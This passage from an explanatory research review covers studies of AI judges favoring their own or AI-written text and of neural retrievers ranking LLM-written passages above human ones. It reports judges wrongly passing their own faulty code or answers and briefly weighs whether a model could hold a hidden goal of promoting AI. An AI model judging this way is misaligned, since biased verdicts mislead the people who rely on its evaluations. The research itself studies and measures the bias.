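Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first most often, but the outside judges also ranked them first overall, so a simple count of wins would overstate its bias. Relative to the outside judges' rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own answers much more than Claude Opus 5 did. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers low, but higher than the other judges did. Scores can also be misleading, since GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did on a five-point scale but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

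The preference was slightly smaller when the answers showed their authors' names. It was also smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, or eight to nine points.

These results conflict with the near-zero premium for product descriptions, but the tasks differ. A medical answer gives its author many choices about what to include. A model whose standard for a good answer includes listing every side effect will write such answers and mark down those that leave some out. Product descriptions based on the same features leave less room for such differences. If this explanation is right, the medical judges are applying their own standards consistently, and those standards may be good or bad. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the audit can't show whether a model's own ranking or the outside judges' ranking is closer to expert opinion.

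### Related models and their students

Same-family preferences are usually modest where researchers find them, ranging from about 3 to 12 points. Awuni and colleagues measured preferences of 3.4 to 8.4 points, which did not shrink when they controlled for human annotators' verdicts. Żatuchin cites a clinical study by Philipp and colleagues in which judges favored related models by 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models.

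Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no preference among Llama or Mistral judges for text from related models. In the product, abstract and film data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text about two points less often than the additive model predicts, but one pair of related models is weak evidence. The medical audit reports a family effect of 1.27 places, but that figure includes models judging their own answers, so it doesn't isolate a preference for related models.

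A difference of a few points can change which model wins a close comparison. Awuni and colleagues note that their average effect of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a model as its judge. In their own data, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

Models can also be related through training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the larger models judge the students against one another. For each student, the preference leakage score compares its win rate with its teacher as the judge, *w*<sub>own</sub>, and its win rate with the rival student's teacher as the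 judge, *w*<sub>other</sub>:

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - w_{\text{other}}}{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}$$

The published score averages this over the two students in a pair. If a student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, the score is 24%, which in this case equals the gap in percentage points.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% with the teachers themselves as judges. It fell to 8.9% with closely related models as judges, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with more distantly related ones, such as GPT-3.5. Scores were close to zero when students of GPT-4o were compared with students of Llama, and all the large scores involved Gemini. The teachers could not reliably recognize their students' answers, so the preference does not seem to require recognition.

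These results make the suspicion about GPT-4o and the photo critiques more plausible. They also complicate the other audits. Many models are trained partly on text from other developers' models, so the "other model" in a comparison may have been trained on the judge's output without this being disclosed. If a judge also favors models trained on its output, the comparison will understate its preference for its own text.

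### Limits for comparisons with human work

Most of these audits reveal little about how judges treat human writers, because they compare models only with one another, so a general preference for AI prose cancels out. A judge could pass the Roytburg, Yang and medical tests and still prefer nearly any AI text to a person's. The product, abstract and film data are an exception because every AI text in them competed with a human one.

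Agreement among judges doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares four model judges with two clinicians on whether 50 medical answers handled uncertainty appropriately. All four judges approved more answers than the stricter clinician did, which comparing the judges only with one another would not have revealed. The clinicians are an imperfect standard, since they agreed on only 74% of the answers.

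A panel of judges from different developers therefore reduces bias against rival models more than it reduces bias against human writers. Suppose five judges all favor AI text over human text by 40 points, and one of them favors its own text by another 10. Averaging their verdicts reduces that extra preference to two points but leaves the shared preference at 40.

Audits can still help people choose an AI tool. The product data suggest that a seller gains little from using the same model as the buyer, compared with using one that writes well. The medical results suggest that matching models could matter more for longer answers that involve more choices about content, although that audit included no answers written without AI.

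Researchers could adapt the control used by Roytburg and colleagues to include human work. On problems with an answer key, they could replace the judge's wrong solution with a person's wrong solution to the same problem, which none of these audits did. If the judge voted for AI mistakes more often than for human mistakes of the same kind, the better quality of AI answers could not easily explain the difference.

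## Tests of what causes the preference

Roytburg and colleagues found that judges usually support their own bad answers only slightly more than other models' bad answers. Models might show this small bias, and the larger preference for AI text over human text, because they recognize their own writing, favor predictable text, favor a particular style or react to information about the author. Correlations can't easily separate these causes, because a model's own text is usually both predictable to it and written in its usual style. A better test changes one factor and keeps the rest the same, but few experiments fully manage this.

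Most of this research compares texts written by different models, so it mainly concerns models' preference for their own text. Some of the proposed causes would also apply to the general preference for AI text.

### Self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favor their own writing because they recognize it. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models were best at recognizing their own summaries, and favored them most strongly, when the other summary was by a person.

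The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the versions that recognized their summaries better also favored them more. Better writing did not explain this, since judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before training.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. Their control experiments suggest it could also reflect changes in the models' confidence. They trained some versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels in two summaries, and these versions showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. Both scores average the probabilities a model gives its answers, and the recognition training made those answers more confident. If a model slightly favored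 its own summary on both questions, greater confidence alone would raise both scores.

Later studies disagree about whether models can recognize their own text. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) tested a larger and more varied group of models and found no general preference for their own output. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when the 2024 study asked models which text was theirs, they picked the one they considered best. If so, the preference could cause the apparent recognition rather than result from it.

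*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models, most of which rarely identified any text as their own. When asked whether they had written a text, most were right less than 90% of the time, the score a model would get by always answering "no" if each of the ten had written a tenth of the texts. When asked to name the author, they did little better than guessing.

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites more positive results. In one experiment, a Llama 3 chat model recognized its own text on several tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. The experimenters also found a pattern in the chat model's internal activity that they could adjust to make it claim or deny authorship. This is causal evidence about claims of authorship, but testing the recognition hypothesis would require adjusting the same pattern and checking whether the model's preferences also changed.

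### Predictable text

A model could also favor its own text without identifying the author, because the text is familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. Of the eight models tested as judges, GPT-4 most strongly preferred its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

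Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, for six of the other judges. They grouped pairs of answers by how much more predictable one was than the other, then compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. At a given difference in predictability, these four chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. Each judge's own answers were also more predictable to it on average. A preference for predictable text would therefore be enough to make a judge appear to favor its own answers, even if it didn't recognize them.

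The same preference for predictable text could help explain the general preference for AI text, if AI writing is more predictable to other models than human writing is. But Wataoka and colleagues did not vary an answer's perplexity while keeping its meaning the same. Predictable answers may also be clearer or more conventional, and a judge could be responding to those qualities. The researchers left GPT-4, the most biased judge, out of this test because they could not obtain its word probabilities.

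### Comparing recognition with familiarity

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested both explanations with judges that checked answers against lists of pass-or-fail requirements. The tasks were programming problems, medical conversations and instructions such as "no commas". A program could check the code and whether answers followed the instructions, but it could not check the medical answers, so the standard for those was a majority vote of five models.

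The study looks at the requirements that an answer failed and counts how often the judge wrongly passed it:

$$R = \frac{\text{rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers}}{\text{average rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' answers}}$$

On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. The ratio of these rates is 20, and a ratio of 1 would mean no own-model preference. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was only 1.3, but it passed 78% of its own failures and 58% of unrelated models', a gap of 20 percentage points. Ratios can mislead when the rates differ this much between judges.

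The table shows how the combined ratio varied with features of the answers. The perplexity and recognition rows cover nine downloadable judges, and the length rows cover all twelve judges.

| Answers compared | Code | Medical | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable quarter | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Judge identified its own answer | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Judge did not identify its own answer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
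| Judge's shortest own answers | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Judge's longest own answers | 5.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

If familiarity fully explained the preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers that are about equally predictable. On code it was well above 1, so something else was probably involved. The medical ratio was barely above 1, and no preference remained on the instructions. The matching is also rough, because a judge's own answers could still be the most predictable in that quarter.

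On code, judges showed the preference only when they identified their own answers. This supports the recognition hypothesis, but a program's apparent correctness might lead a judge both to pass it and to identify it as its own. On instructions, recognition made little difference.

A third possible explanation for the code results is that models repeat their mistakes. A model that misreads a programming problem may write a faulty program and later judge it correct for the same reason. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's code with that of three other strong models, using only tests that both programs had failed. The ratios were still between 5.5 and 12.3. This controls for test difficulty, but GPT-5 could still be more likely to repeat its own misreading of a problem than another model's.

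### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for a judge to recognize its own text. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained their answers. The experiment focused on pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

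This small change made judges choose the correct answer more often. In a follow-up with four more judges, the improvement was 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points. Human annotators saw no difference in quality, and the judges reacted less to the same kind of change in other models' answers.

The substitutions also reduced recognition, but that does not fully account for the improvement. Mistral Small had the largest gain of the four judges, although it had identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the substitutions. In another test, Mahbub and Feng changed the style of a judge's code without changing what the code did. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, it chose the correct program 23% of the time before the change and 55% after. Its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. The percentages imply a sample of only about 22 programs, but the gain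 evidently did not depend on the judge recognizing its own code.

Familiarity could explain these results, since an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits partly because AI detectors identify a model's writing by how much such edits reduce its predictability. Their experiment shows that wording affects the model's choice, but it can't separate the effect of recognition from that of familiarity.

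Mahbub and Feng also had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. This should have removed any stylistic reason for the judge to prefer its own answer. Instead, judges identified their own answers more often and were more likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. Mahbub and Feng concluded that once the styles matched, judges chose the answer they agreed with.

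A test of style against belief swapped the explanations, so that the rival's correct choice came with reasoning written by the judge and the judge's wrong choice came with reasoning written by the rival. The three stronger judges became more likely to accept the correct choice. Style could therefore sometimes outweigh a judge's earlier opinion.

### Style, length and polish

Rewriting both answers is a more direct test of style. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. In the published examples, this reduced models' preference for their own answers, measured against a panel of other models, by 30% to 61%. The preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 points for the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B.

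The remaining preference may come from content, because DeepSeek kept each answer's meaning largely intact, as a comparison of the texts' numerical representations suggested. But giving two answers the same style also makes them equally predictable and harder to recognize, so this experiment also supports the idea that wording affects the preference but doesn't show how.

Length is easier to change on its own, but shortening a text can also remove useful content. Asking for shorter photo critiques made the judges in the Ghiasvand study choose AI critiques less often, and some of that drop may reflect lower quality. In the Pombal study, own-model preference was stronger for longer code and medical answers, but not for longer answers to the instructions. The stronger preference may be because judges find longer answers harder to check.

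The strongest evidence that polish causes the preference comes from the résumé experiment. The larger models usually preferred summaries they had polished over the human originals, although the facts were nearly the same. But "polish" includes changes to grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure. An experiment that changed these one at a time would show which of them make models more likely to choose a text, and whether a careful human editor could get the same advantage.

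### Labels that name the author

All of these causes can operate when the model isn't told who wrote a text. Authorship labels have a different effect. The table shows how often people chose AI text in two experiments. The first three rows come from *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, which compared human texts with versions by three models, and the last comes from the Queneau experiment by Haverals and Martin.

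| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51% | 35% | 68% |
| Summaries | 55% | 39% | 77% |
| Persuasion | 51% | 36% | 68% |
| Literary style | 55% | 48% | 62% |

Correct labels lowered the share of preferences for AI text, and swapped labels raised it. The texts were the same in each condition, so the labels caused the change.

Like people, models in the Queneau experiment chose GPT-4's version less often when the texts were correctly labeled. Their rate fell from 49.4% to 29.8%, a larger drop than people's. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and with a flattering label for the AI ("written by an award-winning AI"), and found similar effects.

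A model can therefore favor AI prose and still penalize an AI label. Suppose a model chooses AI text 75% of the time when nothing is labeled, which is odds of 3 to 1. If correct labels divide those odds by 6, they fall to 0.5 to 1, and the model chooses the AI text 33% of the time. If swapped labels multiply the original odds by 6, they rise to 18 to 1, and the share rises to 95%. The model's preference for the prose itself is the same in all three cases, and only the labeling differs.

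In the Queneau experiment, correct labels divided the models' odds of choosing the AI text by about 2.3. Without labels, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, and the same effect would lower that share only to 78%. Nobody has tested labels on those descriptions, but the calculation shows that a label could count against AI text without removing its advantage.

### Labels that say "your own"

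Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose prewritten sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each chose 20 sentences from a list of 200 describing story events, characters, settings and styles. They did this 30 times and then judged all the selections. In 51% of cases, a simple statistical test could identify which model had made a selection, compared with 10% by chance.

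Without labels, some judges scored their own selections up to 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, while one scored its own 0.90 points lower. These differences largely disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. After they excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the remaining judges scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher. They also found no significant preference when they kept all ten judges.

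Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as the cause, since each model made characteristic choices that should have been familiar to it. But the sentences were prewritten and the judges saw them in random order, so the selections may have differed little in perplexity. The result fits better with the idea that own-model preference depends on prose, or on content that a model composed itself.

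The same judges then scored selections labeled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". A selection scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another model's, and its real source made no detectable difference. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

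The effect was smaller on research proposals, at 0.20 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality. But judges scored feasibility 0.12 points lower when a proposal was supposedly their own, which simple favoritism would not predict.

When labels name a particular model, its reputation may contribute to the preference. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude appeared to favor itself and Gemini appeared to disfavor itself. They also cite Marioriyad and colleagues, who found that models ranked sources in the order expert, human, language model and unknown. These preferences could come from opinions about AI in the training data, but the experiments did not test where they came from.

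### Preference training

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people like. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If these people prefer thorough, polished prose, this training could teach a model both to write that way and to favor similar writing when it judges text.

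*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favored text by the language models they were built from slightly more than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of openly available models, also favored Tulu's text more than those trained on a different dataset did. This suggests that training data can shape a judge's preferences, but the study compared only text by different models and didn't test human writing.

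Some models show own-model preference before they receive any preference training, so that training isn't necessary for it. In one comparison in *Beyond the Surface*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favored its own answers by 25.6 points and the chat version by 0.2. But the two versions judged different answers, and the base version was probably a worse judge, so the difference does not prove that further training reduces the preference.

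The same study trained Llama and Qwen models on one set of example conversations. Llama's preference for its own text fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The shared training may have made the models write and judge more alike. That would reduce each model's preference for its own text while leaving, or even strengthening, any preference they share. The experiment did not measure whether either model became more likely to choose AI text over human text.

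No published experiment appears to test directly whether preference training creates the general preference for AI prose. Researchers could train copies of one base model on different preference data, then have each copy choose between human and AI descriptions with the same facts. If one copy's data rewarded plain human writing and another's rewarded polished AI writing, a difference in their choices would show the effect of the training. The copies might not all favor AI writing, since the reward model in the *New Yorker* test usually chose the human paragraphs.

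### Whether the preference requires a goal

The causal evidence is strongest for labels, because experimenters can change a label without changing the text. Experiments with polished résumés, synonym substitutions and answers rewritten in one style also provide good evidence that wording affects the preference. Recognition and familiarity may explain how wording affects a model, but no experiment has convincingly separated them. The case that preference training causes the general preference is still mostly theoretical.

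If a model had a goal of promoting AI, correct labels should increase its preference for AI text by showing it which texts came from AI. In the Queneau experiment, correct labels reduced that preference. A model with that goal would also have little reason to abandon its own wrong answer just because two words had changed.

The "your own selection" label comes closest to evidence of favoritism. But it was compared with the label "another language model", which most judges marked down, and that doesn't fit well with a goal of promoting AI as a whole. These experiments can't rule out a hidden goal in every model, but they show that ordinary responses to wording and labels are enough to produce the preferences researchers have measured.

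## Ranking tests in text search

The selectors and judges in the experiments so far read every option before choosing. A search engine can't do that, because its collection may hold millions of passages. It uses a retriever to narrow them down, and a passage that the retriever ranks low is unlikely to reach any reader, human or machine.

Many modern retrievers are dense retrievers, which compare vectors, as résumé-matching systems do. An encoder, usually a small language model such as BERT, converts every passage into a vector of several hundred numbers in advance. When someone searches, the encoder converts the query too, and the system ranks passages by the dot product of the two vectors:

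$$s(q,d) = \langle h_q(q),\, h_d(d) \rangle$$

Here *h* is the encoder's output for query *q* or document *d*. Supervised training uses queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, with no labels for who wrote them. The encoder learns to give these pairs high scores and other pairs low ones.

### Paired collections of human and AI passages

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test. It used two collections from before the chatbot era. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 claims to check against them, and NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 questions. Llama 2 rewrote every passage in both collections, and ChatGPT also rewrote the SciFact abstracts. The prompt asked only for a rewrite and did not include the queries, so the models could not tailor passages to them. Each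 rewrite kept its original's relevance label, and the retriever then ranked both versions in one collection.

The test is fair only if the two versions are equally useful. Annotators who did not know the sources judged which version was more relevant to a query for 50 pairs from each collection. The majority verdict was "equal" for every SciFact pair and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. On writing quality, it was "equal" for 86% of the SciFact pairs and 90% of the NQ320K pairs. The annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, and allowing ties may have hidden slight preferences. Each retriever also searched the human and AI collections separately and scored similarly on both, so the rewrites weren't much easier to find on their own than the human texts were.

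### NDCG and the relative difference

The tests measure ranking quality with normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It gives credit for each relevant result, with less credit for lower places:

$$\mathrm{NDCG@}k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

In these two collections, rel is 1 if the result in place *i* is relevant and 0 otherwise. A relevant result adds 1 to the total in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. *Z* is the total for a perfect ranking, so the best possible score is 1, or 100 as a percentage.

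Dai and colleagues calculated NDCG twice from the same ranking, first counting only the human passages as relevant and then only the AI passages. They compared the two scores as follows:

$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}} - \mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{AI}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}} + \mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{AI}}\right)} \times 100\%$$

A negative result means that the system ranked AI text higher. For the dense retriever ANCE on SciFact, the first-place scores were 15.3 for human passages and 24.7 for AI passages. Dividing the gap of −9.4 by the average of 20 gives −47%. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) prints the formula without the ½, which would give −23.5%. But its table lists −47.0 for ANCE, so Xion and Nejdl evidently divided by the average too.

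The percentage makes the bias sound larger than it is, since the scale runs from −200% to +200%. When only first place counts, each score is the percentage of queries with a relevant passage from that source at the top. ANCE put a relevant human passage first for 46 of the 300 claims and a relevant AI passage first for 74, so the AI versions came first in 62% of the 120 claims where either came first. The table converts the other results the same way, using the Llama 2 rewrites.

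| System | SciFact difference | AI share of relevant first results | NQ320K difference | AI share of relevant first results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | +25.6% | 44% | +70.5% | 32% |
| BM25 | +23.9% | 44% | +16.5% | 46% |
| ANCE | −47.0% | 62% | −26.9% | 57% |
| BERM | −37.0% | 59% | −51.8% | 63% |
| TAS-B | −45.3% | 61% | −7.1% | 52% |
| Contriever | −25.5% | 56% | −22.6% | 56% |

The four dense retrievers all favored AI text, a tendency that Dai and colleagues named source bias. TF-IDF and BM25, older methods that count the words a passage shares with the query, favored human text, possibly because people wrote the queries and tend to use the same words as other people. The preference for human text is less stable, since BM25 showed no preference at the top rank when ChatGPT had rewritten the text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes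 word-matching methods as varied in their preferences.

Many search systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that rescores the best results. On SciFact, two re-rankers were tested on the top 100 results from BM25, which ranks by word matching. The AI-written share of relevant first results rose from 44% to 61% with one re-ranker and 67% with the other, so a word-matching first stage doesn't prevent a biased re-ranker from favoring AI text.

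The bias is weaker when more of the top results are counted. ANCE's relative difference on SciFact was −47% for first place but −14% for the top five, where there is often room for both versions. The bias's effect therefore depends on how many results people read. Researchers have since reported source bias in image and video search too.

### Perplexity as a proposed cause

Dai and colleagues found that the AI rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals. They suggested that encoders, which are built from language models, match predictable text more easily. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, tried to show that low perplexity causes higher scores. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable passages, and ANCE gave those passages higher relevance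 scores. In three collections, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8. But averaging removes most of the variation between passages, so even this strong a correlation doesn't mean that perplexity has much influence on any one passage's score.

Wang and colleagues then estimated the effect with a two-stage regression, a method from economics:

$$P_d = \beta_1 S_d + \tilde{P}_d, \qquad \hat{R}_{q,d} = \beta_2 \hat{P}_d + \tilde{R}_{q,d}$$

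*S* is 1 for an AI passage and 0 for a human one, and *P* is the passage's perplexity. The first stage predicts perplexity from the source alone. The second uses that prediction to explain the retriever's score. The terms with a tilde are what each stage leaves unexplained. A negative *β*₂ means lower perplexity raises the score. The estimate was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and significantly negative in 10 of them.

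This method works only if the source affects the score through perplexity and in no other way. With a single yes-or-no predictor, the estimate amounts to a ratio:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\text{average AI score} - \text{average human score}}{\text{average AI perplexity} - \text{average human perplexity}}$$

The regression would attribute the whole gap in scores to perplexity even if retrievers favored AI passages for their structure or vocabulary, so it can't show that perplexity is the cause.

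Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. BERT first learns to predict missing words, then learns retrieval. They prove that, under simplified conditions, a small change to a passage's vector that makes its words more predictable also raises its relevance score. One condition is that retrieval training preserves the link between the encoder's vectors and the words they predict. The argument implies that encoders that model language better also retrieve better but have more source bias.

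Their correction subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity when the system ranks passages:

$$\tilde{R}_{q,d} = \hat{R}_{q,d} - \hat{\beta}_2 P_d$$

Because *β*₂ is usually negative, surprising passages gain points. The correction needs no retraining, and 128 examples were enough to estimate it. On a set of web searches, it reduced TAS-B's relative difference for the top three results from −49% to −10%, but moved ANCE's from −21% to +35%. Of the 18 combinations, ten ended up favoring human text, and five had a larger imbalance than before. Search quality usually fell by less than two points, but a BERT retriever's score on COVID-19 papers fell from 53.7 to 45.9. The formula also can't distinguish original prose from garbled text, since both are surprising.

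### Retrievers before and after supervised training

The dense retrievers in the original test had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl therefore asked whether the bias comes from dense retrieval itself or from this training. They took four retrievers trained only on unlabeled text, then trained separate copies on MS MARCO, on the human-written passages in each test collection, and on the AI versions of those passages. The table gives the relative differences for first place.

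| Retriever and test | No supervised training | MS MARCO | Human passages | AI passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
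| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before supervised training, the eight results were evenly split between favoring human text and AI text, so dense retrieval doesn't inherently favor AI text. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight favored AI text. Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift toward AI text, but in three cases the retriever favored AI text more strongly before training than after.

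Some of the MS MARCO results are also less reliable because the training made several retrievers much worse at search. AugTriever TQGen+ put a relevant passage first for 46% of the SciFact claims before the training but only 10% afterward, so its score of −75.9 depends on about 29 claims. Contriever provides better evidence. Xion and Nejdl used a public version that had already been trained on MS MARCO and still searched well. It favored AI text on both collections, whereas the version without that training favored human text.

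The last two columns show what might happen as AI text enters the training data. On NQ320K, the copy of Contriever trained on human passages scored +96.4, while the copy trained on AI rewrites of the same passages scored −49.7. AI versions made up 26% of relevant first results with the first copy and 62% with the second, compared with 45% before either kind of training. In all eight comparisons, the copy trained on AI text favored AI text more than the copy trained on human text did. Part of the effect may come from familiarity with the passages, since the training and test questions draw on the same collection. Testing the retrievers on a new collection would show how much of the preference carries over.

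Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs. They reattached the part of BERT that predicts words to each encoder, to measure how predictable a passage was to the retriever itself. For each query, they checked whether the more predictable of the two versions got the higher relevance score. If predictability drove the ranking, the more predictable version should score higher well over half the time. The rate was close to 50%, and for Contriever on SciFact it was 42% before supervised training and 46% after training on MS MARCO. The measure may be noisy, because training changes the encoder's vectors while the reattached part stays the same. The result still counts against the idea that these retrievers simply prefer text that is more predictable to them.

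### How relevance labels can create the bias

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that combine human passages with AI rewrites. They measured each source's share of the top five places, giving higher places more weight:

$$\mathrm{NDSR}_c@5 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,[\text{source}_i = c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

The reported difference is the human share of the weighted places minus the AI share, so −0.10 means that human passages took 45% and AI passages took 55%. AI passages made up about half of each collection, so a difference of −0.10 corresponds to an exposure ratio (the AI share of what a system shows divided by the AI share of what it could have shown) of about 1.1.

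The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, with an average score of about −0.10 (negative scores favor AI text). Eight other retrievers had mixed preferences. One general-purpose model, BCE, favored human text by an average of 0.20, which means AI passages got 40% of the weighted places.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of the unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO with the same procedure. The table gives the AI share of the weighted top five, averaged over the 14 datasets.

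| Retriever | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 49% | 53% |
| E5 | 51% | 55% |
| SimCSE | 42% | 54% |

Every average rose, although some datasets showed no increase. These retrievers still searched well afterward, unlike some of Xion and Nejdl's. This is the best evidence that relevance training can create source bias, but it also shows that the bias is modest when readers see five results.

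The proposed mechanism starts with the labels. Besides being more predictable, MS MARCO passages with a "relevant" label contain slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. Neither trait depends on the query. Under idealized conditions, the best scoring rule a retriever can learn is:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{frequency of the passage as a right answer to the query}}{\text{frequency of the passage as a wrong answer to the query}} + C$$

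Both frequencies refer to the training data. For a given query, *C* is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Any trait that is more common among right answers raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with the query.

Suppose that 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong answers in the training data are fluent. Given two passages with equally relevant content, a retriever that learned this pattern would add log(0.6/0.4) to the fluent passage's score and subtract the same amount from the other's. The resulting gap of about 0.81 is enough to decide many close rankings. The retriever would therefore rank fluent AI rewrites above their originals even though its training data contained no AI text.

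Huang and colleagues found signs of this tendency in the retrievers' vectors. The average difference between the vectors of AI passages and their human originals pointed in a similar direction across datasets. It also pointed partly in the same direction as the average difference between the vectors of right and wrong answers in MS MARCO. These two differences were more similar than 99.7% of random pairs of vectors.

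They also changed the wrong answers in training. In one version, the wrong answers for each query were passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries, so right and wrong answers should have had similar styles. The average preference for AI text was 0.023. It rose to 0.097 when some of the wrong answers were unlabeled passages that looked similar to the right one, and to 0.109 when all of them were. This fits the mechanism, but the first version also made the training task easier and the resulting retriever less accurate, so style may not be the only cause.

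A second remedy removes the part of each passage's vector that points in the average AI direction:

$$v' = v - \langle v, n\rangle\, n$$

Here *v* is the passage's vector and *n* is a vector of length 1 in that direction. On five datasets, this reduced the average bias by 90% for ANCE but by only 33% to 52% for four other retrievers. The rest of the bias may come from differences that don't lie along a single direction. The preference persisted when Huang and colleagues made the AI passages longer, so it wasn't explained by AI passages being shorter.

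*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) provides independent support, finding that supervised retrievers learn to favor certain documents whatever the query. Comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics rank higher, while niche, fragmentary or highly technical documents are harder to find even when they are relevant. Annotators label only some documents, and such summaries are overrepresented among them. Valentini and colleagues did not compare human and AI text, but a chatbot's rewrite probably resembles one of these summaries more often than a forum post or a laboratory note does.

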